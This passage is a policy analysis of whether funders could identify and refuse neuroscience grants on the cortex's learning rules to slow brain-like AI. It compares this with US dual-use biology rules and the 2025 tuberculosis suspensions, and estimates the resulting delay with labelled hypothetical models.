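The NIH grant *Combining myoelectric training with sleep-based memory reactivation to improve motor recovery* supports a Northwestern University project to help stroke patients whose arm muscles contract together when they shouldn't. Patients train with a computer that responds to their muscles, and the researchers try to strengthen what the patients have learned by reactivating the memory during sleep. A funder applying any of the five rules would keep this grant.

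| Grant | Right decision | Rules that clearly get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kerlin's study of dendrites | Refuse | None |
| Harnett's study of error signals | Refuse | Stated purpose |
| Milstein's theory of learning | Refuse | Brain region |
| Wellcome's study of errors inside neurons | Refuse | Stated purpose, level |
| Gulati's study of sleep after stroke | Fund | Brain region, level, method |
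| Sleep and stroke in rats, from Grantome | Fund | Method |
| Noradrenaline and stroke therapy, Dallas | Fund | Brain region |
| Muscle training and sleep, Northwestern | Fund | None |

Eight hand-picked grants can't give an error rate, but they show which mistakes to expect. The purpose rule keeps every medical project, but it also keeps half of the others. The region and method rules do more damage to medicine, because helping people relearn how to move requires studying the parts of the brain that learn.

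The output rule made no errors, but it was bound to do well because it is almost the same as the definition of what the funder wanted to refuse. In practice, its success would depend on whether reviewers could agree on what a project's main result would be.

Funders would find some grants very hard to classify. NIH's *Vagus nerve stimulation drives plasticity through inhibitory interneurons* begins with the approved stroke treatment and then examines how precisely timed stimulation changes particular circuits. The answer could lead to a better device and reveal something about how the cortex controls its own learning. A funder trying to separate the two kinds of grant would have to choose between these results, even though the researchers can pursue both.

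Alison Barth's NIH project at Carnegie Mellon University, *Synaptic plasticity in sensory learning*, is hard to classify for another reason. She points out that cell types and connections are remarkably similar across the cortex, and wants to find out whether new and rewarded sensations trigger a common set of changes in it. This is close to the uniformity that worries Byrnes. But even if she found such changes, an engineer still wouldn't have an equation to program. Reviewers might disagree about whether the result was a big step towards the learning rule or a description of where synapses change.

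### Could software or review panels do the sorting?

Keyword searches are easy to run but unreliable. A search for "memory consolidation" would flag medical projects such as Northwestern's, as well as research on the drug zatolmilast. Even simple counts of grants can be wrong. A study in the journal *Genetics* used keywords to measure NIH support for fruit fly research and found a decline. *Meeting Report*, an account of a 2016 genetics conference, describes how the NIH then searched verified grant records with more elaborate methods and found no decline. The NIH had an interest in finding none. Still, fruit flies are far easier to search for than credit assignment, so keyword counts of credit assignment research would probably be less reliable.

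The NIH's review panels look more promising, since scientists already send applications to panels with the right expertise. One panel is called Learning, Memory and Decision Neuroscience. In 2026 NIH awarded Anne Takesian $452,713 for a project that this panel had reviewed. She will measure the release of VIP, a signalling molecule, and study how it helps reshape the cortex. At the end of her abstract, she writes that she hopes to help people with stroke and epilepsy.

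Two other projects funded in the same year seem closer to what a funder would want to refuse. Kamran Diba at the University of Michigan is studying how tiredness and time of day affect patterns of hippocampal activity thought to support memory, and NIH lists an experiment to prolong some of that activity artificially. According to NIH, Sara Aton, also at Michigan, is testing whether sleep selectively strengthens synapses between neurons that took part in storing a memory. A special panel reviewed both applications, so a funder that refused everything from the learning and memory panel would have stopped Takesian's work but not these two projects.

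### How many mistakes would a good reviewer make?

A funder would probably have to rely on expert readers to tell the two kinds of grant apart. Nobody has tested how accurately they could do this, so the following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a funder is about to pay for 1,000 grants, and 60 of them are about the brain's learning algorithms. A reviewer recognises 80% of these 60 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

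learning-algorithm grants cut: 0.80 × 60 = 48

other grants cut: 0.05 × 940 = 47

The reviewer has judged 94% of the grants correctly, yet almost half of the cuts are mistakes. This happens because there are so many other grants that even a small error rate produces a lot of errors. If p is the share of grants that the funder wants to refuse, s the share of these that the reviewer recognises, and f the share of other grants wrongly flagged, then:

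share of cuts that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Some of the 47 would never have helped a patient, so the medical harm would be smaller than if all 47 were medically useful. But the funder wouldn't know which ones were useful.

Small changes in the assumptions make a big difference. Two of the rows below use the NINDS categories, on the assumption that 300 of the 1,000 grants are basic/basic, including 45 of the 60 that the funder wants to refuse.

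| Method | Learning-algorithm grants cut | Other grants cut | Share of cuts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, as above | 48 | 47 | 51% |
| Reviewer wrongly flags 1% | 48 | 9 | 84% |
| Reviewer wrongly flags 10% | 48 | 94 | 34% |
| Only 20 grants to find, not 60 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Cut everything basic/basic | 45 | 255 | 15% |
| Reviewer reads only basic/basic grants | 36 | 13 | 73% |
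| Two independent reviewers must agree | 38 | 2 | 94% |

Cutting a whole NINDS category would be the worst method by far. Using two reviewers looks best, but the calculation assumes that they make unrelated mistakes. Reviewers would tend to misjudge the same grants, such as the one on vagus stimulation and interneurons, so the second reviewer would help much less. The two reviewers would also let 22 of the 60 learning-algorithm grants through.

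The most practical improvement is to have a reviewer read only the basic/basic grants. This automatically protects 700 grants, including the stroke study in the first section, and most trials in patients. For example, NIH's *Mechanisms of paired vagus nerve stimulation in human chronic stroke*, which received over $1 million in one year, should be safe. The drawback is that this method also spares 24 of the 60 learning-algorithm grants.

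These counts understate how much a missed grant matters, because a laboratory often has several. UC San Diego lists four NIH research grants that funded the lever-pressing study by Wright and colleagues. If a reviewer had an independent 80% chance of recognising each grant, the chance of stopping all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With only one grant left, the laboratory might still have continued the experiment, but more slowly.

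### How would applicants respond?

These calculations assume that applicants have no reason to hide anything. Today Kerlin and Milstein can mention machine learning openly, and doing so may even help them. Once a funder started refusing such projects, applicants would stop mentioning it, so a rule that worked well on old abstracts would work less well on new ones.

Applicants could often add a medical purpose without lying, because the research might help patients. The NIH already asks every applicant for a statement of public health relevance. In NIH's *Understanding how activity drives diverse spine structural interactions*, that statement opens with how the brain is thought to store information. With a strong incentive, any competent scientist could make such a statement sound more medical.

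The fall in basic applications to NINDS suggests that many scientists would respond to a ban. Between 1997 and 2012 they were reacting to a preference that the institute hadn't intended to express and its reviewers didn't share. A ban would be a much clearer signal, and it would reinforce existing incentives. NIH's 2026 post includes a statement from its mental health institute that, when funding basic research, it gives priority to work likely to have value for future treatments. There doesn't seem to be a good study of how often applicants in the last two years have rewritten proposals in response to such priorities.

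Incentives can work in the other direction too. From 2016 to 2022, NINDS set aside $5 million a year for R01s that were entirely basic/basic and had narrowly missed the funding cut-off. This paid for about 12 to 15 extra grants a year. The rules excluded basic projects that contained any experiment on disease, so an applicant with three basic aims and one disease aim had a reason to drop the disease aim. A cut would give the same applicant a reason to put it back.

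A careful funder could ignore the medical sentences and judge the aims, as NINDS staff do. Scientists would then have to change their experiments as well as their abstracts. The mouse team in the first section could add a group of mice with strokes and compare how the two groups learn. This would cost more and take longer, so judging the aims would have some effect. But the healthy mice would still provide the data about the cortex's learning rule, and doctors might learn something useful from the new group.

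The funder could also check what laboratories published and refuse to renew the grants of those that had strayed into research on the brain's learning algorithms. That would be hard to do fairly, because research on a treatment can lead to the learning rule without anyone hiding their aims. *Seth Hays CV*, the publication list of a scientist who works on vagus nerve stimulation for stroke and spinal cord injury, includes a 2025 paper on how the timing of neuromodulators controls plasticity in the adult cortex through the eligibility trace. This effect of timing is part of a learning rule, but therapists also need to understand it to time the stimulation.

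## Does dual-use policy offer a model for neuroscience?

There is precedent for a funder refusing good science like the mouse study because of what someone else might do with the results. Since 2012 the US government has had written rules for biology research that could help someone cause an epidemic, with definitions, review committees and, more recently, a ban. If that system works, a funder worried about AI could copy it.

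The rules concern dual-use research, which people could use to do harm as well as good. Nearly all science fits that description, so officials use the term dual-use research of concern (DURC) for the small part they think needs watching. Neuroscientists also debate dual use, but they mostly discuss drugs and devices that armies or police might want.

### Bird flu and two short lists

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin, such as making a vaccine ineffective. The government acted only after a scare in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The change required only a handful of mutations. A government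 advisory board first asked both teams to leave the details out of their papers, then changed its mind, and the papers appeared in 2012.

The policy that the government issued that year and extended to universities in 2014 combined a definition with two lists. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences DURC* (2024), the definition covers life-science research "reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, information, products or technologies that could be directly misapplied" in a way that seriously threatens public health, farming or national security, among other things.

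The first list contained 15 germs and toxins, including Ebola, anthrax, smallpox and the 1918 flu virus. Stony Brook University's *DGoF Frequently Asked Questions* still shows it. The second list contained seven kinds of result, such as making a germ more harmful, helping it spread or making it resist treatment. Reviewers considered the definition only if a project involved something from each list. If the project also met the definition, the university and the funder agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, perhaps by adding security, changing the experiment or limiting what the team published. The research usually went ahead under supervision.

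The government was stricter with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In October 2014 it stopped paying for experiments likely to make them more dangerous. The pause affected about 20 projects, roughly half of which received exemptions before it ended in December 2017.

Because of the lists, most biologists could tell within minutes that the rules didn't apply to them. A neuroscientist recording brain activity in mice, for example, had nothing to report.

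### A ban replaces supervision

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* came out on 6 May 2024 and was due to take effect a year later. Ordinary DURC became Category 1. According to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, this category still required a listed germ or toxin and a listed result, although the list of germs was longer. Category 2 was for germs that might cause a pandemic. The definition also changed. The version in Texas Tech University's *Appendix A* drops the word "directly" and includes research that people could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification".

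On 5 May 2025, the day before these rules were due to begin, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ a new or stronger ability. NIH (2026) said in a memo that the order superseded NIH's implementation of the rules. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, agencies had to end funding for risky life-science research in certain foreign countries. They also had to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States, at least until a new policy was ready.

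The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and all its predecessors. It was due in 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026. It still uses seven kinds of result to define which research is covered, but it has no list of germs. It covers research with any harmful microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of the seven results and could have significant negative consequences for society. Federal money can't pay for such research. Reviewers can approve a borderline project only after concluding that it isn't the forbidden kind.

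Everyone who applies for federal life-science money will have to state in writing whether the project might qualify. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the university will weigh the risks and benefits with the researcher. A single national panel will then advise the funder, within 90 days where practicable. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

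Officials and microbiologists disagree about how much ordinary research this policy will restrict. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says the policy isn't meant to impede basic or applied research. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy's categories are so broad that they will make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

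It's too early to say who is right, because NIH doesn't seem to have put the policy into practice yet. Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers includes NIH notices up to 16 November 2026, but it still has the policy under future changes and shows no NIH guidance on how to apply it. One passage of the policy calls for that guidance by 17 November, 120 days after the policy's date. Another allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027.

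### What a broad filter did to tuberculosis research

In response to the 2025 order, NIH (2025) announced on 18 June 2025 that it would end support for some foreign projects and suspend others that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis studies among the suspended awards.

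Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infection, about 1.3 million a year, and drug resistance makes it much harder to treat. Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis studies came under the order's clause on making a germ resistant to treatment. A scientist who wants to know how the bacterium survives an antibiotic may alter one gene at a time and see which changes help it survive. Such an experiment can fit the clause's literal wording because it can make the bacterium resistant, even though the scientist wants to find a drug that overcomes the resistance. In other suspended studies, scientists were trying to weaken the bacterium.

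NIH and its critics agree on much of what went wrong inside the agency but draw opposite conclusions. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said staff at its infectious disease institute had identified the projects that might fall under the definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH called the removals inappropriate, and its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers had considered safe.

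An agency that believes some of its grants are dangerous might reasonably pause all the doubtful ones and then examine them, but NIH's examination has taken a very long time. In its notice of 28 July 2026, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH said all the projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would remain paused until it set its own requirements. There doesn't seem to be any public report of NIH restoring one. A laboratory that can't pay its staff for a year may have nobody left to restart the work.

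No independent reviewer has published a judgment on each suspended project, so there is no way to calculate an error rate. Treatment Action Group isn't neutral, since it wants the tuberculosis funding restored, but other scientists shared its concern. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* describes a July 2025 letter objecting that the suspensions included research that had long been considered essential to public health and was already heavily scrutinized.

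Tuberculosis isn't among the 15 germs and toxins on the old list, so the earlier rules would not have covered these studies. The seven results alone cover much more research, because they describe what an experiment does to a germ, regardless of its purpose. A funder who cut learning-algorithm research would have no such list to start from, so the cut would resemble the 2025 suspensions more than the narrower 2012 policy. It would also catch medical work, because researchers who want to improve stroke therapy have to study how a healthy brain learns, just as tuberculosis researchers have to handle resistant bacteria.

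The episode also casts doubt on expert review, which was the best method of sorting neuroscience grants. NIH's experts read the grants, and their superior overruled them. A funder with several years to prepare and no presidential order to obey could probably do better. But officials who run any such system will tend to fear missing one dangerous grant more than stopping ten harmless ones.

### Drugs, devices and soldiers

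Neuroscientists have discussed dual use differently. In 2012 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *Neuroscience, conflict and security*, a report that divided the possible military uses of neuroscience into improving the performance of one's own forces and degrading the enemy's. The first group included drugs and mild electrical stimulation that might help soldiers stay alert or learn faster. The second included chemicals that act on the central nervous system and could knock people out without killing them.

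There was already evidence that the second idea was dangerous. In 2002 Russian forces pumped drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. The Royal Society's panel didn't think anyone could make such a weapon safe, because people in the same room inhale different amounts and differ in age and health. It wanted governments to settle whether the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed these chemicals. It also wanted neuroscientists to learn early in their training that others could misuse their work.

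Governments took nine years to act on the chemicals. In December 2021, the countries in the Convention voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using them as an aerosol isn't a legitimate form of law enforcement. This closed an apparent loophole, because the Convention lets police use some chemicals, such as tear gas, that armies may not use in war. The decision is the closest the neuroscience debate has come to a prohibition, and it restricts only one use of the drugs. Anaesthetists can still give patients fentanyl, and scientists can still study how it affects neurons.

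Most proposals have been milder. In *From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse* (2018), Marcello Ienca, Fabrice Jotterand and Bernice Elger considered neurotechnology, such as brain implants, that both hospitals and armies might use. They rejected an outright ban because it would delay treatments for patients. Instead, they proposed a "neurosecurity framework" of regulation proportionate to the risk, ethical guidelines, and efforts to make scientists aware of misuse. Knowledge also moves from the military to medicine. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded prosthetic arms and brain implants that help injured people. The three ethicists were worried about technology that militaries were already developing, which makes their case for restriction stronger than one based on hypothetical brain-like AGI, but they still thought a ban would harm patients too much.

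The Human Brain Project, a European effort to study and simulate the brain, ran from 2013 to 2023 with European Union funding that could support only civilian applications. In 2018 the project's ethics group published an opinion on "responsible dual use". *The Limits of Dual Use*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by several of the same authors, argues that the line between civilian and military research doesn't work. Armies treat brain injuries, police forces and intelligence agencies are civilian in many countries, and a company can sell the same device to a hospital and a defence ministry. A funder who checks only whether a project is military will therefore miss most of the possible harms.

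They suggested naming political, security, intelligence and military uses and asking which of them a project might serve. This is a better question, and a funder worried about AI could ask a similarly specific one, such as whether a result would help someone train a machine to learn as the cortex does. But the four categories leave out the user Byrnes worries about. A commercial laboratory that copied the cortex's learning rule to build a useful assistant wouldn't be acting for a government or an army. It might have good intentions, and the danger would come from an accident. Their opinion did cover AI and robotics, since the project built brain-inspired computers, but mainly because of what states might do with them.

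UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It isn't binding, and it mainly protects people whose brains a technology measures or alters, covering their privacy, their consent and the special position of children and employees. Studying a mouse's dendrites under a microscope raises almost none of these issues. In an earlier recommendation, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks governments and companies to anticipate misuse of neurotechnology. Neither recommendation calls for funders to hold back research on how brains learn.

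### Would the mouse study count?

The US rules can be tested on the mouse study by comparing it with the ferret experiments that prompted them. The conditions below come from different versions of the policy.

| Condition | Ferret flu experiments | Mouse study of credit assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Life-science research | Yes | Yes |
| Could provide harmful knowledge | Yes | Yes, if the AI worry is right |
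| Involves a dangerous germ or toxin | Yes | No |
| Produces one of the seven results | Yes, a virus that spreads more easily | No |
| Harm is reasonably anticipated | Yes | Doubtful |
| Others could misuse it directly, or after a minor change | Yes, if they were skilled virologists | No |

The mouse study involves no germ, so the 2026 policy would not legally restrict it. The team would still have to fill in the new form, because the policy applies to all federally funded life science, but they could truthfully answer no. But a funder could write a similar rule that covers work without germs, so the last two conditions matter more.

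An idea, such as a learning rule, can count as DURC if it satisfies the other conditions, though people sometimes object that these policies are for dangerous materials. The older definition includes "knowledge" and "information", and in the 2026 policy the harm to society can include an information hazard, meaning harm from the spread of true information. The ferret papers alarmed officials because they listed mutations.

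Whether anyone could "reasonably anticipate" harm from the mouse study depends partly on whom you ask. In its guidance on a similar phrase, the U.S. government now counts research as having the potential for a bad outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Marblestone, who thinks AI developers have already mastered learning rules, would presumably see very little chance of harm from the mouse study. Byrnes would see more danger in the field as a whole, but even he needn't think that one set of recordings is likely to reveal the cortex's algorithm.

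Reviewing projects one at a time creates a difficulty here. Suppose that each grant on credit assignment has a 1 in 500 chance of supplying a crucial piece of the learning rule, and that funders pay for 60 of them a year for ten years. (These numbers are invented.) A reviewer would probably consider each grant safe. The chance that at least one of the 600 supplies such a piece is:

1 − 0.998⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

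Reviewers of germ research can sensibly judge each project separately because a single experiment can create a dangerous virus. Reviewers who used the same procedure for research on the brain's learning algorithms would approve nearly every grant, whether or not the field as a whole was dangerous. Lowering the threshold for rejection would solve that problem, but reviewers would then also have to reject many grants that contribute nothing to AI.

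The criterion that the mouse study most clearly fails to meet is direct misuse. Someone would have to turn the recordings into an equation and the equation into a program, then get the program to work on small problems and later on large ones. They would also have to give the program a measure of success. Engineers can't yet do this even with the teaching signals that Francioni and Harnett found.

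Backpropagation shows how long these steps can take. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method in 1986 with a description clear enough for any programmer to follow. It didn't transform image recognition until 2012, after computers got far faster and researchers had collected millions of labelled pictures. A new learning rule would probably spread much faster today, because the computers and data already exist. Even so, a reviewer in 1986 could hardly have said the paper was open to harmful use after a minor modification.

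The 2026 policy would affect some neuroscience for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers often trace which neurons connect to which using a crippled rabies virus with a coat altered so that it infects only the cells they choose. Changing which cells a germ can infect is one of the seven results. Reviewers would presumably allow the work, since the virus can't spread on its own beyond neighbouring neurons. But scientists who map wiring would have extra paperwork, including those who map the hypothalamus, which Byrnes wants mapped sooner.

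One clause doesn't mention germs and is broad enough to cover AI risk, though probably by accident. It requires an agency to assess whether a project in a foreign country with inadequate oversight could threaten public safety, the economy or national security. An official who shared Byrnes's worry could use the clause to question a credit-assignment grant abroad, but not the work of the team at MIT.

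### Does an idea need earlier control than a virus?

Supporters of a cut can reasonably reply that the mouse study does fail the tests, but that the tests are wrong for ideas. DURC review is one of several barriers between a scientist's discovery and an epidemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes others, including safety rules for engineered DNA and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Under NIH guidance on Harvard's list, by July 2027 grant recipients must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. A terrorist with a list of mutations therefore still needs the materials, a laboratory and considerable skill.

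A learning rule has fewer barriers after publication, because anyone can copy it for free and nobody can take it back. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who unexpectedly produces a forbidden germ must stop at once and notify officials within 24 hours. That makes sense for a virus, which a laboratory can lock in a freezer or incinerate. A neuroscientist who stopped work after finding the cortex's learning rule would still know the rule, and so would the rest of the laboratory. If control can work at all, it may have to come before the discovery, when direct misuse is still years away.

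The argument is sound within limits, so failing the "directly misapplied" test shouldn't end the discussion. Its strength depends on how much hardware a brain-like AGI would need, which nobody knows. If it needed a huge data centre, governments could monitor data centres and chips, much as they screen DNA orders, and wouldn't need to keep the idea secret. If it could run on a few ordinary machines, as some people fear, the idea would be almost the only thing left to control.

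The reply also has to address a drawback of acting early. The further a finding is from any use, the harder it is to predict that use. In 1995 nobody could have predicted that studies of sound maps in rats would lead to a stroke treatment, and nobody can predict now which study of dendrites would matter to AI. An early control has to cover more research to be effective, so it also restricts more medically valuable work.

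Physicists' attempt to keep nuclear research secret gives some support to both sides. In early 1939 Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction in uranium, and perhaps a bomb, would be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. He asked colleagues to keep their measurements secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published theirs that April. By 1940 American physicists had arranged with journals to hold back sensitive papers, which worked much better. So scientists can withhold ideas, but one unwilling laboratory can undermine the effort. The physicists also had a great advantage over neuroscientists, because they knew exactly which measurement was dangerous. They kept doing the research because they feared Germany would do it first.

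A funder could try to give neuroscience what the physicists had by writing a new list of dangerous results. It might include a local learning rule that trains large networks as well as backpropagation does, or a way of choosing memories to replay that lets a network learn for years without forgetting. Reviewers could recognise either result much more easily than they could judge whether a grant was "about" the learning algorithm. But a recording from a mouse can't show that a rule works in a large network. Researchers would have to show that in a computer simulation, so a review based on the list would mostly cover simulations and wouldn't stop the mouse study.

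The 2026 US dual-use policy explicitly exempts purely computational research from its prohibitions unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The White House has promised only a group of officials to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy alludes to AI's risks but doesn't ban its use, even in hazardous biology.

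## How much delay would a cut buy, and would narrower cuts do better?

If a funder could identify the right grants and had the power to refuse them, the mouse team would lose its money, but other laboratories, charities and companies would keep looking for the cortex's learning rule. The delay to powerful AI would depend on how much of the search the funder had been paying for, how much of that money others replaced, and whether AI developers needed the rule at all.

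### Public money

NIH grants for neuroscience rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, Mesa reports in *Establishing a baseline* (2025), an analysis for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Over the same period, neuroscience's share of NIH funding for outside researchers rose from 17.3% to 28.4%. These figures cover everything the NIH classifies as neuroscience, and some of the growth probably came from research on diseases of old age. Medical schools' funding from the National Institute on Aging, for instance, rose by 178% between 2011 and 2020. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the $10.5 billion pays for research on the brain's learning algorithms. A comparable total for 2026 will take a while, because the fiscal year ended only on 30 September.

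The BRAIN Initiative, an NIH programme that began in 2013, is closer to the subject. It pays for tools that record and map neurons, and it supported both the 2017 experiment on place cells and the H01 map of human cortex. Its budget has swung sharply:

| Fiscal year | Cures Act money | Regular NIH money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $450 million | $230 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $172 million | $230 million | $402 million |
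| 2025 | $91 million | $230 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $195 million | $234 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if regular money stays the same | None | $234 million | $234 million |

The 2026 figures come from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*. The earlier ones follow from its reporting and from figures published by the American Brain Coalition, which campaigns for the programme. The split for 2023 and 2024 assumes that regular funding didn't change.

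These swings came from the 21st Century Cures Act and had nothing to do with AI risk. The 2016 law fixed ten years of payments in advance, in amounts that varied a lot from year to year. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* shows the account that holds this money falling from $1,085 million in 2023 to $407 million in 2024. The payments end after 2026, and The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked for $468 million of regular funding in 2027 to fill the gap.

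A cut may also not show up in a funder's total budget. The NIH awarded 37% fewer neuroscience grants in 2025 than in 2024, although its total budget barely changed. One reason is that it now pays for several years of some grants at once, which leaves less for new ones. It has also been slow to commit its money, and in early July 2026 it was 42 days behind its usual pace, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation directorate that covers the behavioural sciences had announced no new calls for applications by late August.

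These disruptions unintentionally test what a cut would do. If papers on credit assignment become scarcer over the next few years, researchers could estimate how much progress depends on grants. It's too early to do that now, since most papers coming out describe experiments that laboratories began before 2025.

### Private money

The most prominent private investment is in a start-up called Flourish, whose founders include the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon. SiliconANGLE, summarising a Wired article, reported in June 2026 that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos (*AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, 2026).

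Flourish plans to have its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes. One of its subjects will be cortical columns, small cylinders of tissue that some neuroscientists regard as the cortex's repeating unit. The company wants to cut AI's power use more than tenfold and to sell a model that keeps learning on people's own devices. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. This is fairly close to what Byrnes worries about, a commercial team studying the cortex to build cheaper AI that learns continuously.

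Flourish may not succeed. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, written shortly before the deal closed, reports that the company had no product and hadn't demonstrated a working model. Its investors were mostly relying on Reardon's record. Some of the $500 million will also go on computers and engineers. Still, spent evenly over five years, the full sum would be $100 million a year, or nearly a quarter of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget.

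Charities and private institutes also pay for this research, and some of them want it to lead to better AI. The Simons Foundation's *Center for Computational Neuroscience* hopes that its models of the brain will lead to new machine-learning systems. The Allen Institute's *Developing AI models that learn like a real brain* presents the work of a young researcher who is trying to build such models. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, paid for a programme that trains AI experts in neuroscience laboratories, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *NeuroAI program connects AI experts with neuroscientists*. None of these organisations would have to stop if the NIH did, and neither would China, whose national brain project has brain-inspired computing among its official aims.

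Some work has already moved from public to private hands. Sebastian Seung's laboratory at Princeton spent years developing software that traces neurons in microscope images. In *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*, the laboratory announces that it has stopped this work and that a company, Zetta AI, will take it further.

If a cut pushed more research into companies, less of it might become public. A company can keep a discovery secret, which would stop other developers from copying it. But AI safety researchers wouldn't know about it either, perhaps until a product using it was on sale.

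### A simple model of the delay

Some invented numbers help to show how the pieces fit together. Suppose that finding the learning rule would take ten more years at today's pace. Half of the progress comes from publicly funded research, and a cut stops 80% of that half, which is 40% of the total. The remaining work then takes:

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 years

That is a delay of almost seven years. But if companies, charities and foreign governments replace half of what was lost, progress slows by only 20%:

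10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 years

The discovery now comes 2.5 years later. This delays powerful AI only if brain research would have led to it first. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected delay is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 years, or three months.

More generally, let T be the years of work left, p the public share of progress, c the fraction of that share that the cut stops, r the fraction of the loss that others replace, and q the chance that the brain route sets the date of powerful AI. Then:

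x = pc(1 − r)

expected delay = q × T × x / (1 − x)

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Delay in finding the rule | Expected delay in powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| Others replace none of the loss | 6.7 years | 8 months |
| Others replace 90% of it | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| The cut stops 60% of public progress, not 80% | 1.8 years | 2 months |
| Public share is a quarter, not half | 1.1 years | 6 weeks |
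| 20 years of work remain, not ten | 5 years | 6 months |
| Chance that the brain route comes first is 1 in 100 | 2.5 years | 9 days |
| Chance that the brain route comes first is 1 in 2 | 2.5 years | 15 months |

The 60% row matches the most practical way to sort grants, which is to have a reviewer read only the basic/basic applications. Even that row is optimistic for a single funder, because c is a share of all public research, including research that other governments pay for. Disease research would also supply some of the missing knowledge.

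The formula makes progress proportional to money, which is doubtful. If a laboratory kept its best project and dropped its weakest, its progress would fall by a smaller percentage than its budget. But companies hire neuroscientists whom universities have trained with public money, so a long cut might also slow the companies several years later.

Timing also matters in a way the formula leaves out. If Flourish did find what it wants within five years, stretching the public effort from ten years to 12.5 would make no difference.

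### Would the brain route come first?

The most important input is probably q, the chance that brain research sets the date. It multiplies everything else, and informed people could estimate it at anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. Replacement is the next most important, since a cut causes no delay if others make up the whole loss.

Another way to estimate q is to guess the chance each year that developers reach powerful AI without using anything new from neuroscience. If that chance is 20%, the chance that they still haven't done it after ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which is close to the one in ten above. It would be about 35% if the annual chance were 10%, and about 3% if it were 30%.

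The simple model slightly overstates the delay. If the brain route would have come first and the cut delays it by 2.5 years, another route may succeed in that time. With this correction, the expected delay is about two and a half months if another route has a 20% chance of succeeding each year, nine months if the chance is 10%, and 17 days if it is 30%.

AI progress in 2026 makes a low value of q more likely. Language models have become much better at programming and mathematics this year, mainly because developers gave them more computing power and more training by trial and error. Discoveries about the cortex contributed little. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also plan more than $650 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to The Next Web. That is over 60 times what the NIH spent on all neuroscience grants in 2024 and 1,300 times what Flourish raised.

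Someone who agrees with Byrnes can reply that progress in language models may yet stall, in which case q could be large. AGI might also be built mostly from language models but need one ingredient from the brain, such as continuous learning. Brain research would then affect when AGI arrives even though the AGI wouldn't be brain-like, which is a reason not to set q to zero. But if Marblestone is right about learning rules, that ingredient is unlikely to be a new method of credit assignment.

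AI may shorten the brain route too. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in mapping the brain's wiring. If AI also sped up the study of learning, reducing the remaining work from ten years to five, the same funding cut would cause a delay of 1.25 years instead of 2.5.

### Ending programmes that aim to improve AI

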